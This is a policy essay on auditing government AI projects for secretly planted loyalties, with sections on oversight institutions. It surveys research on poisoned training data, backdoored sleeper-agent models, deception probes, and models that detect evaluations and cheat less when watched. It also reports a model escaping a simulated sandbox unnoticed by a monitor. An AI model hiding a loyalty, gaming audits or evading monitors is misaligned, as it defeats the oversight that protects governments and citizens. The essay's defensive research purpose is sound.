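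A name also lets auditors compare the suspected principal with other people. When the auditors knew both the name and the condition, 18% of the middle-sized model's answers showed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% when they substituted four other politicians.

*A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, one entrant's account of a July 2026 hackathon, describes a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The model denied having a hidden loyalty whenever the entrant asked. But when the entrant gave it identical business scenarios with only the company's name changed, it recommended strict scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. The entrant tested only one small model, but the method needs few resources and is easy to repeat.

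### Searching through names and conditions

Auditors of a real model would know neither the principal nor the condition. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of the two and comparing the results. With A possible principals, C possible conditions and n audits of each pair, this takes A × C × n audits. They used 20 audits per pair, each a whole conversation conducted by an AI auditor.

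| Possible principals | Possible conditions | Audits, at 20 per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 2,000,000 |
| 30 senior figures in a state project | 500 | 300,000 |
| 30 senior figures in a state project | 1, already known | 600 |

Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive, which is fair for a small research team, but a government could afford one. At an assumed $5 per audit, the 300,000 audits would cost $1.5 million and the 2 million, $10 million.

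False alarms are also manageable if ordinary models rarely look loyal. Suppose the loyal model gives a loyal-looking answer in half of the audits that use the right pair and in a tenth of those that use a wrong one. If the auditors run 20 audits per pair and flag every pair with at least eight such answers, they have an 87% chance of flagging the right one. They will also flag about six of the other 14,999 by chance, which they can easily retest. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time before its loyalty training, and at that rate the same rule would flag nearly every pair.

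A short list of suspected principals keeps the search manageable, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the existence of a specific principal a "defensive foothold". The list should include the director and the head of government, and the controllers shouldn't be able to remove a name.

The list could still leave out the real principal, such as a deputy whom nobody thought important. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a range of up to 2,000 insiders, and adding that many to the list would take another 20 million audits. Listing someone similar to the principal might be enough to raise suspicion, because one of Lamerton and Roger's test models also favoured some politicians who resembled its principal, but the auditors could then suspect the wrong person.

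Conditions are harder to list than people because a plotter could choose a condition that no auditor would think of. The 500 in the example is arbitrary. When the automated audits had the politician's name but not the condition, they couldn't clearly distinguish the real principal from the substitutes.

Detecting a subtle loyalty would also take far more than 20 audits per pair. The test models urged people towards violence, which is easy to recognize. A model in a ministry might favour the minister in just 55% of its assessments instead of 50%. To detect that difference reliably, auditors would need about 1,600 assessments of the minister and as many of someone comparable.

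### Reading the training data

The most encouraging result in Lamerton and Roger's experiments came from examining the training data. They took three training sets with different shares of poisoned examples, drew 100 random samples from each, and had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each sample was.

| Share of poisoned examples | Samples with the highest rating | Poisoned samples among them |
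|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Roughly 22 of the 300 samples were probably poisoned. The monitor gave nine of these the highest rating, so it caught around 40% of them. It also gave the highest rating to six clean samples, or about 2% of them. These counts are too small to give precise rates.

Suppose a project fine-tunes a model on a million examples, of which 300 are poisoned, and the same rates hold. The monitor would flag about 120 poisoned examples and 22,000 clean ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would take roughly one person-year, which a national project could easily staff. One confirmed example would be enough to start an investigation. In a pre-training set of ten billion documents, the monitor would flag over 200 million clean ones, far too many for people to read.

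The poisoned examples in this experiment openly encouraged extreme acts. The monitor would be much less likely to flag examples that describe a minister's decisions a little too kindly. Auditors with a list of suspects could search the data for each name and compare how it portrays that person and their colleagues. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that inspecting the content of the data can miss some kinds of poisoning, so auditors need the model as well.

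### What weights add to a conversation

AuditBench is the largest comparison of auditing tools so far. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, one of which was a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

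| Tools | Success rate across all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that starts many answers for the model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has it write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that has it continue many raw texts | 58.0% |

The three best tools work without examining the model's internals, but they require more access than ordinary chat. In one test, a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. An auditor limited to ordinary chat rarely noticed the favouritism. When the auditor had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who worked for Anthropic, and the auditor found the favouritism in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. A model loyal to a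 minister might similarly reveal which users or topics it treats differently.

White-box tools performed worse than these. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, and slightly lowered it on the models that best resisted questioning. The honesty tool made models report faults they didn't have, so the auditor pursued false leads. Other tools produced relevant evidence that the auditor failed to interpret.

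This is a reason not to assume that access to the weights is enough, but it doesn't show that the weights are useless. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable auditors to have less trouble using the tools. The overall success rates may also overstate how well every tool works, because the auditor knew that each model was hiding something and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. On the most resistant models, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Anyone who planted a loyalty in a government's models would want them to be at least that resistant.

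### Probes and their false alarms

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers as it processes text. Researchers record these numbers for two kinds of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and look for the direction in which the numbers differ between the two kinds. They can then score new text by how far the model's activity points in that direction.

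*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model with a backdoor. The model behaved normally if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and harmfully if it was 2024. The probe recognized the prompts that would set off the harmful behaviour, even though it was built from examples containing neither the trigger nor the behaviour. According to *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), such probes achieved an AUROC above 99%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

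The probe still needed a prompt containing the trigger, so an auditor who never mentions the right year will see nothing unusual. Probes may therefore be more useful as permanent monitors on a ministry's servers, where the real trigger will eventually appear.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate probes on eight models with hidden goals. One model's goal resembled a commercial secret loyalty. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, the model steered questions about AI chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denied doing so. With business customers, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. With users of the free service, it caught only 2% of the model's denials that it had this goal, no better than chance. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model might not "believe"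 it has the goal when the user is not a business customer.

If a probe worked as well on a loyalty, auditors could search for names and conditions with far fewer full audits. They could ask one short question about each of the 15,000 pairs, get about 300 false alarms, and run 20 full audits on each flagged pair. That would take about 6,000 audits instead of 300,000, though the pairs would still have to include the right condition.

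Results varied between the other models too. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, but 63% for one that deliberately did badly at mathematics. It rose to 93% when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. This suggests that the model hadn't previously recognized the goal as its own, and a probe for lies can't detect a false statement that the model doesn't recognize as false.

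A high AUROC can also hide a serious false-alarm problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 97.9%. When its threshold was set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral cases, it caught 56.8% of the falsified ones. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%. The table applies these rates, and those for the Bird Labs model, to a hypothetical ministry whose AI gives a million answers a day, 100 of them disloyal.

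| Probe | Disloyal answers caught per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs, 2% false alarms | 94 | 20,000 |
| *AgentDecept*, 2% false alarms | 57 | 20,000 |
| *AgentDecept*, 1% false alarms | 19 | 10,000 |

A ministry could not investigate thousands of alarms a day by hand, but it could have another model review them first or look for a pattern, such as most alarms involving the same official.

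The probes in *Telling FIBS* detect only statements the model believes to be false. A model loyal to a minister can help without making such statements, for example by leaving an embarrassing fact out of a summary. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* links probes' success to internal conflict in deceptive models. A model that sincerely equated the minister's interests with the country's might have no such conflict to detect.

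### Models that know they are being tested

Most of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in an audit as at work. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), concludes that many properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected. In 96% of runs of one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

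Suspecting that it is being tested needn't change what a model does, but there is some evidence that it can. Using its own tools, Anthropic found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little idea of how the choices changed. In a quick experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

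None of this involved a secret loyalty. But a model secretly loyal to the minister could use the same ability to serve the minister at work and behave perfectly in the audit. If the model could recognize the audit's tests as tests, running 300,000 of them would reveal no more than running one.

Reading the model's written reasoning is also becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was on problems that would take the student about six minutes. A model that can do that might also work out how to help its principal without leaving any written trace.

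AISI also tested whether models could escape a weakly protected simulated sandbox while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but 45% of its attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

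These trends strengthen the case for white-box access. Anthropic measured test awareness by examining the model's internal activity, which can show awareness that doesn't appear in its output. Auditors could use the same method to find and discard tests that a model had recognized as tests. They could also make their tests more realistic by replaying real requests from a ministry, with the same system prompt and tools, and changing only the official's name.

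### How much access outside auditors get now

Outside reviewers of private companies have sometimes worked with far less. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. Still, a review on those terms can only assess the developer's argument, so it is little use if the developer planted the loyalty.

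Auditors also need complete logs, because a developer who selects logs for them can leave out something important even when trying to help. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed some relevant ones. It found the missed transcripts, and a fourth incident, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

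### What the charter should guarantee

Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups lists weights, training data, training code, commit history and logs. The experiments support that list but also suggest additions.

| Access | What auditors could do with it | On Forethought's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model and of checkpoints from each stage | Run probes and see what each stage changed | Yes, though not stage by stage |
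| Unrestricted querying, including raw text completion | Use the tools that did best in AuditBench | Only by implication |
| Training data, including tasks, rewards and grading instructions | Look for examples that favour someone | Yes |
| Training code and its commit history | See who changed the training process, and when | Yes |
| Complete logs, including what staff told AI agents to do | Find an order to plant or hide a loyalty | Yes, for logs in general |
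| System prompts, tools and records of real use | Build realistic tests and find likely conditions | No |
| Names of everyone who could influence training | Draw up the list of possible principals | No |
| Computing power, and permission to make test models | Measure how often the audit finds a loyalty that is really there | No |

Checkpoints from each training stage let auditors compare the model before and after that stage. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI auditor compared a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. That auditor identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than auditors that only queried the model. If a stage that should have taught programming changed how the model represents the minister, auditors would know to read that stage's data first.

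Auditors need the test models in the last row because a clean audit means little if nobody knows how often the method misses a loyalty. Before examining the real model, the auditors could try to pick out models with a known loyalty from a set that also included ordinary ones. If they found only one in five, a clean result on the real model would be weak evidence that it had no loyalty. The test models would need strict protection, since a plotter could use them to practise evading the audit.

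If a charter could guarantee auditors only two kinds of access, the best choice would be the training data and the weights, because auditors may find in one a loyalty they miss in the other. A director might offer a summary instead of the data, or a query service instead of the weights, but the experiments give good reason to refuse both.

### Why the auditors need their own AI

An AI did much of the auditing in these experiments, rating training data, questioning models and judging their answers. Human auditors couldn't read a million examples or hold 300,000 conversations, so they would depend on AI too. If they used the project's own AI, it might share the loyalty. Kwon and colleagues cite research in which a few dozen training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier without noticeably weakening it. They want governments to get evaluation tools from a different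 source than the systems being evaluated.

Political censorship in Chinese models is a real example of the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked these models politically sensitive questions that they often answer falsely. They assumed that if auditors had only Chinese models to check the answers, those models wouldn't flag the falsehoods. Probes did much better, with an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

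This result is promising for auditors whose AI is weaker than the project's. In tests where models secretly worked on a forbidden task, the best probes caught more of the harmful steps than a separate AI that read the transcripts, and used far less compute. The auditors would have to build the probes from their own examples and run them on their own machines, because the project's staff could falsify any readings they provided.

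Auditors would still need other models to read data and ask questions. They could use openly available weights, a model from before the project absorbed its rivals, or one from an allied country. They should run these models themselves, both to protect classified material and because commercial services may refuse the work. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that monitors from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best open models because the companies' services blocked some requests. An outside model could also have a secret loyalty, so auditors should use at least two from unrelated developers and investigate when they disagree.

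## Independent review bodies with security clearance

Even with full access to a model and their own AI, government auditors in the United States today would still work for the executive branch, which also includes some of the most likely principals. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, treats this as a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NSA and individual agencies can all test frontier models. They have good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to a company's chief executive, but much less reason to look for a loyalty to the president they answer to. If they found one, outsiders might never hear of it, because the evaluations are classified.

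The executive branch also has a lot of influence over the companies it tests. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four of them. Officials also grant export licences for chips, bring antitrust cases and decide which products are secure enough for agencies to buy. The essay gives the example of Biden administration officials pressing social media companies to remove posts the officials considered misinformation. Two lower courts found this probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed because the plaintiffs lacked standing. With AI, officials might not have to ask, since a company that wants contracts can guess what they would like.

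The conflict of interest would be worse in a national project, because the executive branch would both train and test the models. Private evaluators such as METR need the developer's consent, and a classified project could refuse it.

### An evaluator that works for Congress

FAI wants Congress to create an evaluator outside the executive branch. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, or a new body with similar independence. It would have legal authority to test the models that agencies use, including ordinary commercial ones. Its staff would look for any sign that a model puts an executive official above the law, report to Congress and publish what they could. In another version of their essay, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman suggest that Congress could instead revive the Office of Technology Assessment, its former scientific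 advisory office.

One proposal is to have independent researchers test commercial models until Congress acts. A company that routinely allowed such tests could tell an official pressing it to plant a hidden loyalty that the researchers would find it. At present, that would be a bluff if the researchers could only query the model, since auditors with that level of access have mostly failed to find planted loyalties.

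The essay also warns that anyone with enough access to check a model can use that access to shape it. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is biased against the president because it mentions his broken promises. The developer retrains the model to pass the test, and the next version is a little more flattering to him. If the evaluator intended this, they have instilled a secret loyalty without touching the weights.

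Moving the evaluator to Congress changes who might do this but doesn't prevent it. A committee chair could complain that a model is unfair to the committee, and an evaluator who depended on the chair for funding might act on the complaint. The evaluator should therefore have read-only access, publish its standards before testing, and never supply training examples. The project should log everything the evaluator tells the developers. The executive branch should also keep its own testers, who would be motivated to find a loyalty to a congressional leader such as the Speaker of the House.

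### Who appoints and removes the reviewers

Recent experience with American watchdogs is discouraging. A president must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons before dismissing an inspector general. On 24 January 2025, President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without doing so. AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general* reports that each got the same two-sentence email about "changing priorities", and that the dismissals covered all but two of the cabinet agencies' inspectors general.

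Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. Judge Ana Reyes found that the president had broken the law but refused to reinstate them, because losing 30 days in office wasn't irreparable harm (Bloomberg Law, *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work*, 2025). She added that he could dismiss them again if they returned (The Washington Times, 2025). In November 2026, senators were still considering nominees for inspector general at the Education and Interior departments (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Nominations*, 2026). The notice rule might therefore delay a president by only a month, which is unlikely to deter one who wants to hide an AI's secret loyalty.

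The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the closest American precedent for a cleared review board. It examines counterterrorism programmes, and at most three of its five members may belong to one party. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members, and a third was already leaving. The Record reports that the one remaining member, a Republican, could not open or close projects, although the staff could continue with approved work. Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reports that a district judge declared the dismissals void in May. The D.C. Circuit appeals court suspended that ruling on 1 July in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), and later put the case on hold until the Supreme Court decided a similar one.

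The president won that similar case on 29 June 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that Congress can't stop a president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The majority reasoned that the commission's powers to make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies are all executive, and that anyone who exercises the president's power must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that members of dozens of other boards probably now serve at the president's pleasure too. The main exception so far is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day.

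*Slaughter* leaves room for some review bodies. The majority accepted that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". It also contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. Justice Thomas didn't join the part with that contrast, so that part had five votes instead of six.

A body that only inspects a national project and reports to Congress could probably have members whom the president can't dismiss, especially if it belongs to the legislative branch. But the president could probably dismiss the members of a board that can forbid a training run. This is a serious problem for the board in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, whose decisions would bind the project.

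The privacy board would be a good test of which bodies' members Congress can protect from removal, since it only investigates and advises but sits within the executive branch. In November 2026, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) was still urging the court to side with the dismissed members. But the judges could avoid the constitutional issue by accepting the Justice Department's argument, reported in MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025), that the board's statute never clearly protected its members.

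GAO has stronger legal protection. Only Congress can remove its head, the comptroller general, who serves a single 15-year term. But the president chooses the nominee. A bipartisan commission of legislators is supposed to recommend at least three candidates, as Lawfare explains, and the previous search took more than a year. This time, commission members say they had less than 24 hours to suggest names, starting on a public holiday, according to *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland's Nomination as GAO Head* (2026), a letter from POGO, a watchdog group that opposes the nominee.

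Eric Ueland, Trump's nominee for GAO, is deputy director of the White House budget office, whose spending decisions GAO has repeatedly found unlawful. His boss, Russell Vought, said in 2025 that GAO "shouldn't exist" (Axios, *OMB director says Government Accountability Office "shouldn't exist"*, 2025). Ueland has denied being a plant (Heckman and Newhouse, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*, 2026). A Senate committee has advanced his nomination, but Republican senator Thom Tillis was keeping it out of a group confirmation vote at the start of December (Heckman, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026).

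Ueland may prove independent, but a president who wanted GAO to overlook a secret loyalty might need only one successful appointment. R Street's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* suggests letting a congressional commission appoint the comptroller general directly, as one now appoints the Architect of the Capitol. This could jeopardize the comptroller general's power to sue the executive branch for illegally withholding money, because the Supreme Court regards decisions to sue as executive. Congress could avoid the problem by directly appointing only the head of a separate AI evaluation office that has no power to sue.

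Britain involves judges in choosing its Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies and must be a current or former senior judge. The prime minister appoints the commissioner on the joint recommendation of the Lord Chancellor, who is a minister, and the heads of the UK's judiciaries. Except in cases such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence, removing the commissioner requires a vote of both Houses of Parliament, and a prime minister with a majority in the Commons often lacks one in the Lords. The weak point is the three-year renewable term, which gives a commissioner who wants to stay a reason not to annoy the government. A longer, non-renewable term would be better.

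| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who can remove them | What it can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departmental inspectors general | President and Senate | President, with notice that courts have not enforced | Investigate and report |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President and Senate | Disputed in court | Investigate and advise |
| Government Accountability Office | President and Senate, after advice from a commission | Congress | Audit and report, and sue for some records |
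| Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Prime minister, on a recommendation that includes senior judges | Both Houses of Parliament, with a few exceptions | Inspect, and block most surveillance warrants |

A charter also has to provide for empty seats. Heckman and Wagner (2026) report in *USPS nominations test the future of bipartisan boards* that the Postal Service's board may have no more than five governors from one party, but that by July 2026 the administration had nominated only Republicans. Blacksberg (2026), in *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*, describes a case in which the president removed every member of a bipartisan commission. If a project may go ahead unless its review board objects, a plotter benefits from emptying the board, whereas if the project needs the board's approval, emptying the board stops it.

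The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum and supermajority rules, which don't depend on protecting anyone from dismissal. For example, a five-member board with at most three members from one party could need four votes to approve a model. The charter should require four votes, not four-fifths of those present. Otherwise, a president could dismiss two members and get unanimous approval from the other three.

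### Who controls the reviewers' clearances

A president who can't dismiss a reviewer may still be able to withhold or revoke the reviewer's clearance. In 2006 the Justice Department's internal ethics office had to drop an inquiry into the lawyers who had approved STELLARWIND because President Bush refused to let its investigators see the programme. The investigators got access only in late 2007, under a new attorney general. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearances of several political opponents.

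Members of Congress and federal judges don't need clearances, because their office gives them access to secrets. Few of them could audit a model, but they could hear a reviewer's appeal or receive a report. The executive branch could still do the background checks on technical staff, with a panel of judges deciding disputed cases. A president might challenge this as an intrusion on executive authority. The charter should therefore also pause the deadline for any pending review when a revoked clearance leaves the team short of staff, so that the model is held until a replacement arrives.

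Having a clearance doesn't guarantee access either. GAO has many cleared staff and can sue agencies that withhold records, but not if the records concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Under a 2011 directive, intelligence agencies must generally cooperate with GAO but can withhold much of what the congressional intelligence committees oversee. Those committees haven't always used GAO. In 2008 its head told a Senate hearing that GAO still had office space at the NSA but wasn't using it, because no one in Congress was asking for work there.

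GAO has audited the nuclear weapons programme for decades and has much more experience there than in the intelligence agencies. It might therefore find an AGI project easier to examine under the Energy Department than under the NSA. The charter should give the evaluator statutory access to the whole project, whichever agency runs it, and prevent the president from using the intelligence exception to block that access.

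### Access to the weights, and the risk of theft

The two laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Livermore, show that outsiders to a project can examine its most sensitive secrets. The government founded Livermore in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Each laboratory has its own designers, supercomputers and experimental facilities, and its experts review the other's work. The United States hasn't tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so it depends on these reviews to know whether its weapons still work.

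This arrangement provides reviewers who are both cleared and competent, but it gives less assurance that they are independent. The Energy Department pays for both laboratories, and the University of California managed both for more than half a century. The reviewers are also looking mainly for honest mistakes. An AGI project's director might hide a secret loyalty on the president's behalf, whereas a laboratory has little reason to do the same with a warhead defect. The weapons laboratories are therefore a good model for the reviewers' expertise and equipment, but not for who should employ them.

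Giving any outside body the weights would increase the risk of theft, because more people would have access to them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND Corporation finding that keeping weights from a determined state may be impossible without the government's help. If 200 people already had access and the outside body added 20, all equally likely to be recruited as spies, the chance that at least one of them was a spy would rise by roughly a tenth.

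Reviewers need to run the model and examine its internal activity, but they don't need their own copy. They could work at the project's site on machines that let out only short written findings. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes up about 4 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the reviewers could send out 10 megabytes a day, copying the whole model would take more than 1,000 years. A spy among them could still pass on what they remembered, but a director who already trusts hundreds of engineers with the weights should have to explain why 20 inspectors can't have access.

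Computing power is a bigger practical obstacle. The auditors might want to repeat a fifth of the training steps over a year. If the original run used $1 billion of computing power, that would cost about $200 million, or roughly a quarter of GAO's recent annual budget. Congress would have to either pay for this separately or reserve some of the project's chips for the evaluator. The evaluator should own and administer those machines, even if they are in the project's building.

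### Power to delay a model, and who hears about it

A report may come too late if the model is already working in ministries or training its successors, so the evaluator would ideally be able to block deployment. In the United States, it is hard to give an evaluator that power and keep it independent. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the comptroller general couldn't dictate budget cuts to the president, because an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. A GAO veto over deployment would therefore be unlawful. An executive board could hold the veto, but after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members.

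A fixed delay might avoid the dilemma. When a company complains to GAO about the award of a federal contract, the law normally freezes the contract for up to 100 days while GAO considers the complaint. GAO only recommends a remedy, and the agency can override the freeze in urgent cases. A federal appeals court upheld this system in 1986. Congress could similarly forbid agencies to use a new model, including for AI research inside the project, until 60 days after the evaluator received full access. If the evaluator disputed the project's claim to have handed everything over, a court would decide when the 60 days began.

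The president could override the delay by sending a written explanation to the leaders of both parties in Congress. A president who was the principal might well do so, but others would then know that he had put an unexamined model into service. Britain has a stricter rule for emergencies. Normally a minister can't use the most intrusive surveillance powers until a judicial commissioner has approved the warrant. An urgent warrant can take effect immediately, but a commissioner must review it within three working days, and the surveillance must stop if the commissioner refuses approval.

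Who receives the findings matters almost as much as the power to delay. The British commissioner reports to the prime minister, who has to publish the annual report but can leave out sensitive parts. That would work poorly if the prime minister were the principal. The American weapons laboratories have a better arrangement, in which their directors write their own assessments of the nuclear stockpile every year. The secretaries of energy and defence have to pass these to the president unaltered, and the president has to send them to Congress. An AI evaluator should go further and send its findings directly to legislators from both parties.

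### How such a body could fail

Evaluators who spend years at a project's site may come to see things as its managers do, or stop expecting to find anything. This is hard to notice from outside, because captured and diligent evaluators both issue clean reports when a model has no secret loyalty. A university or weapons laboratory could test the evaluators by occasionally giving them, without warning, a model with a planted loyalty. Members of either party in Congress should also be able to order an investigation, so that the majority can't block scrutiny of a president from its own party.

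The evaluator could also fall behind technically. In early 2019 MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, admitted to the commissioner that it had been keeping intercepted data without the required safeguards. A tribunal later ruled that this had been unlawful since late 2014. The inspectors had not found the problem themselves, although the law gave them wide access and the commissioner had a panel of technical advisers. An evaluator would have a harder task with a frontier model, which would be far more difficult to understand than a database.

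Higher pay and access to the project's best research models would help the evaluator keep up, but perhaps not for long. Congress could therefore link the length of the delay to the evaluator's success at finding loyalties planted in test models. If it found fewer than half, for example, the delay would increase from 60 days to 120. The project's managers would then have a reason to help the evaluator improve. They would also want the test models to be easy, so they should have no part in making them.

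Politicians can weaken a watchdog more easily by cutting its budget than by passing legislation. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 by ending its funding, and in 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half, though Congress didn't adopt the cut. It would be safer to give the evaluator a fixed share of the project's budget. If it automatically received 2% of whatever the project spent, its funding would grow with the project, and legislators couldn't cut that share without openly changing the law. "No-year" funding would weaken Congress's control over the project, but it would suit the evaluator well because the evaluator could keep working through a budget dispute.

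Finally, the evaluator might discover a loyalty but be unable to tell anyone who could act on it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk. In January 2014 the privacy board, which then had all five members, published a detailed report concluding that the programme had no adequate legal basis, and Congress ended it the following year.

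The privacy board could write so freely partly because the secret was already public. An AI evaluator would need a way to raise the alarm without a leak. The charter could require the evaluator to publish one of three statements about every model: that it had found no evidence of a hidden loyalty, that it had found some, or that it hadn't received the access it needed. None of these would reveal to a foreign spy how the model works. The details would go to the cleared legislators, who could demand an explanation or withhold money without revealing what they had read.

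## Inspection by allied governments

An American president may be able to choose a friendly head for GAO, revoke a reviewer's clearance or leave an oversight board without members, but he can't dismiss an inspector who works for the British or Japanese government. He could send the inspector home, but the allied government would notice and wonder why.

Allies would also look for things that domestic reviewers might ignore. An American tester may not object to a model that quietly favours the United States, but an allied trade ministry that used the model and believed it was neutral certainly would. Under the definition used here, the model would be secretly loyal, with the host state as its principal. Crypto AG's rigged machines worked against allied customers in much the same way.

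Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues more generally that if several governments have real control over a project and one becomes more authoritarian, the others can oppose it. A companion note adds that few leaders of democracies want to be autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want this than a leader picked at random. Suppose that each leader independently has a 10% chance of being willing to become an autocrat if he could. A project with one leader then has a 10% chance of being run by a would-be autocrat, while the chance that a majority of nine leaders are would-be autocrats is below 0.1%. However, this only helps with decisions in which all nine have an equal say.

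An ally's interests also differ from those of the host country's public. The ally might not care about a loyalty that only harmed a minister's domestic rivals. It might also keep a discovery to itself and use it as leverage, so several allies that have to share their findings would be more reliable inspectors than a single ally.

### Five levels of access

| Form of inspection | What it could reveal | Secrets it would expose | What the host could still hide |
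|---|---|---|---|
| Holding copies of log hashes | That someone has rewritten the project's records | The number and timing of log entries | Anything false or missing when the project made the record |
| Testing deployed models on allied hardware | Favouritism in the model's answers and, with access to the weights, in its internal activity | The model's abilities, and possibly its weights | A different model in the host's own ministries |
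| Resident inspectors | Suspicious training data, code changes and orders to AI agents | Training methods, and perhaps military uses | A site or compartment that the inspectors don't know about |
| Joint approval of training runs | What the project plans to train, before it starts | The timetable and scale of the work | Unreported runs, and changes too small to need approval |
| Shared custody of weights | Attempts to unlock a stored model without the allies' consent | Nothing, unless enough custodians collude | A loyalty planted earlier, or an extra copy of the weights |

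Holding hashes costs almost nothing and reveals almost nothing, so a host has little reason to refuse. Controllers could pressure a domestic witness to sign a false version of the log, but would find it harder to pressure a court registry in Canada. Forethought also recommends saving the fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places, some of which could be abroad.

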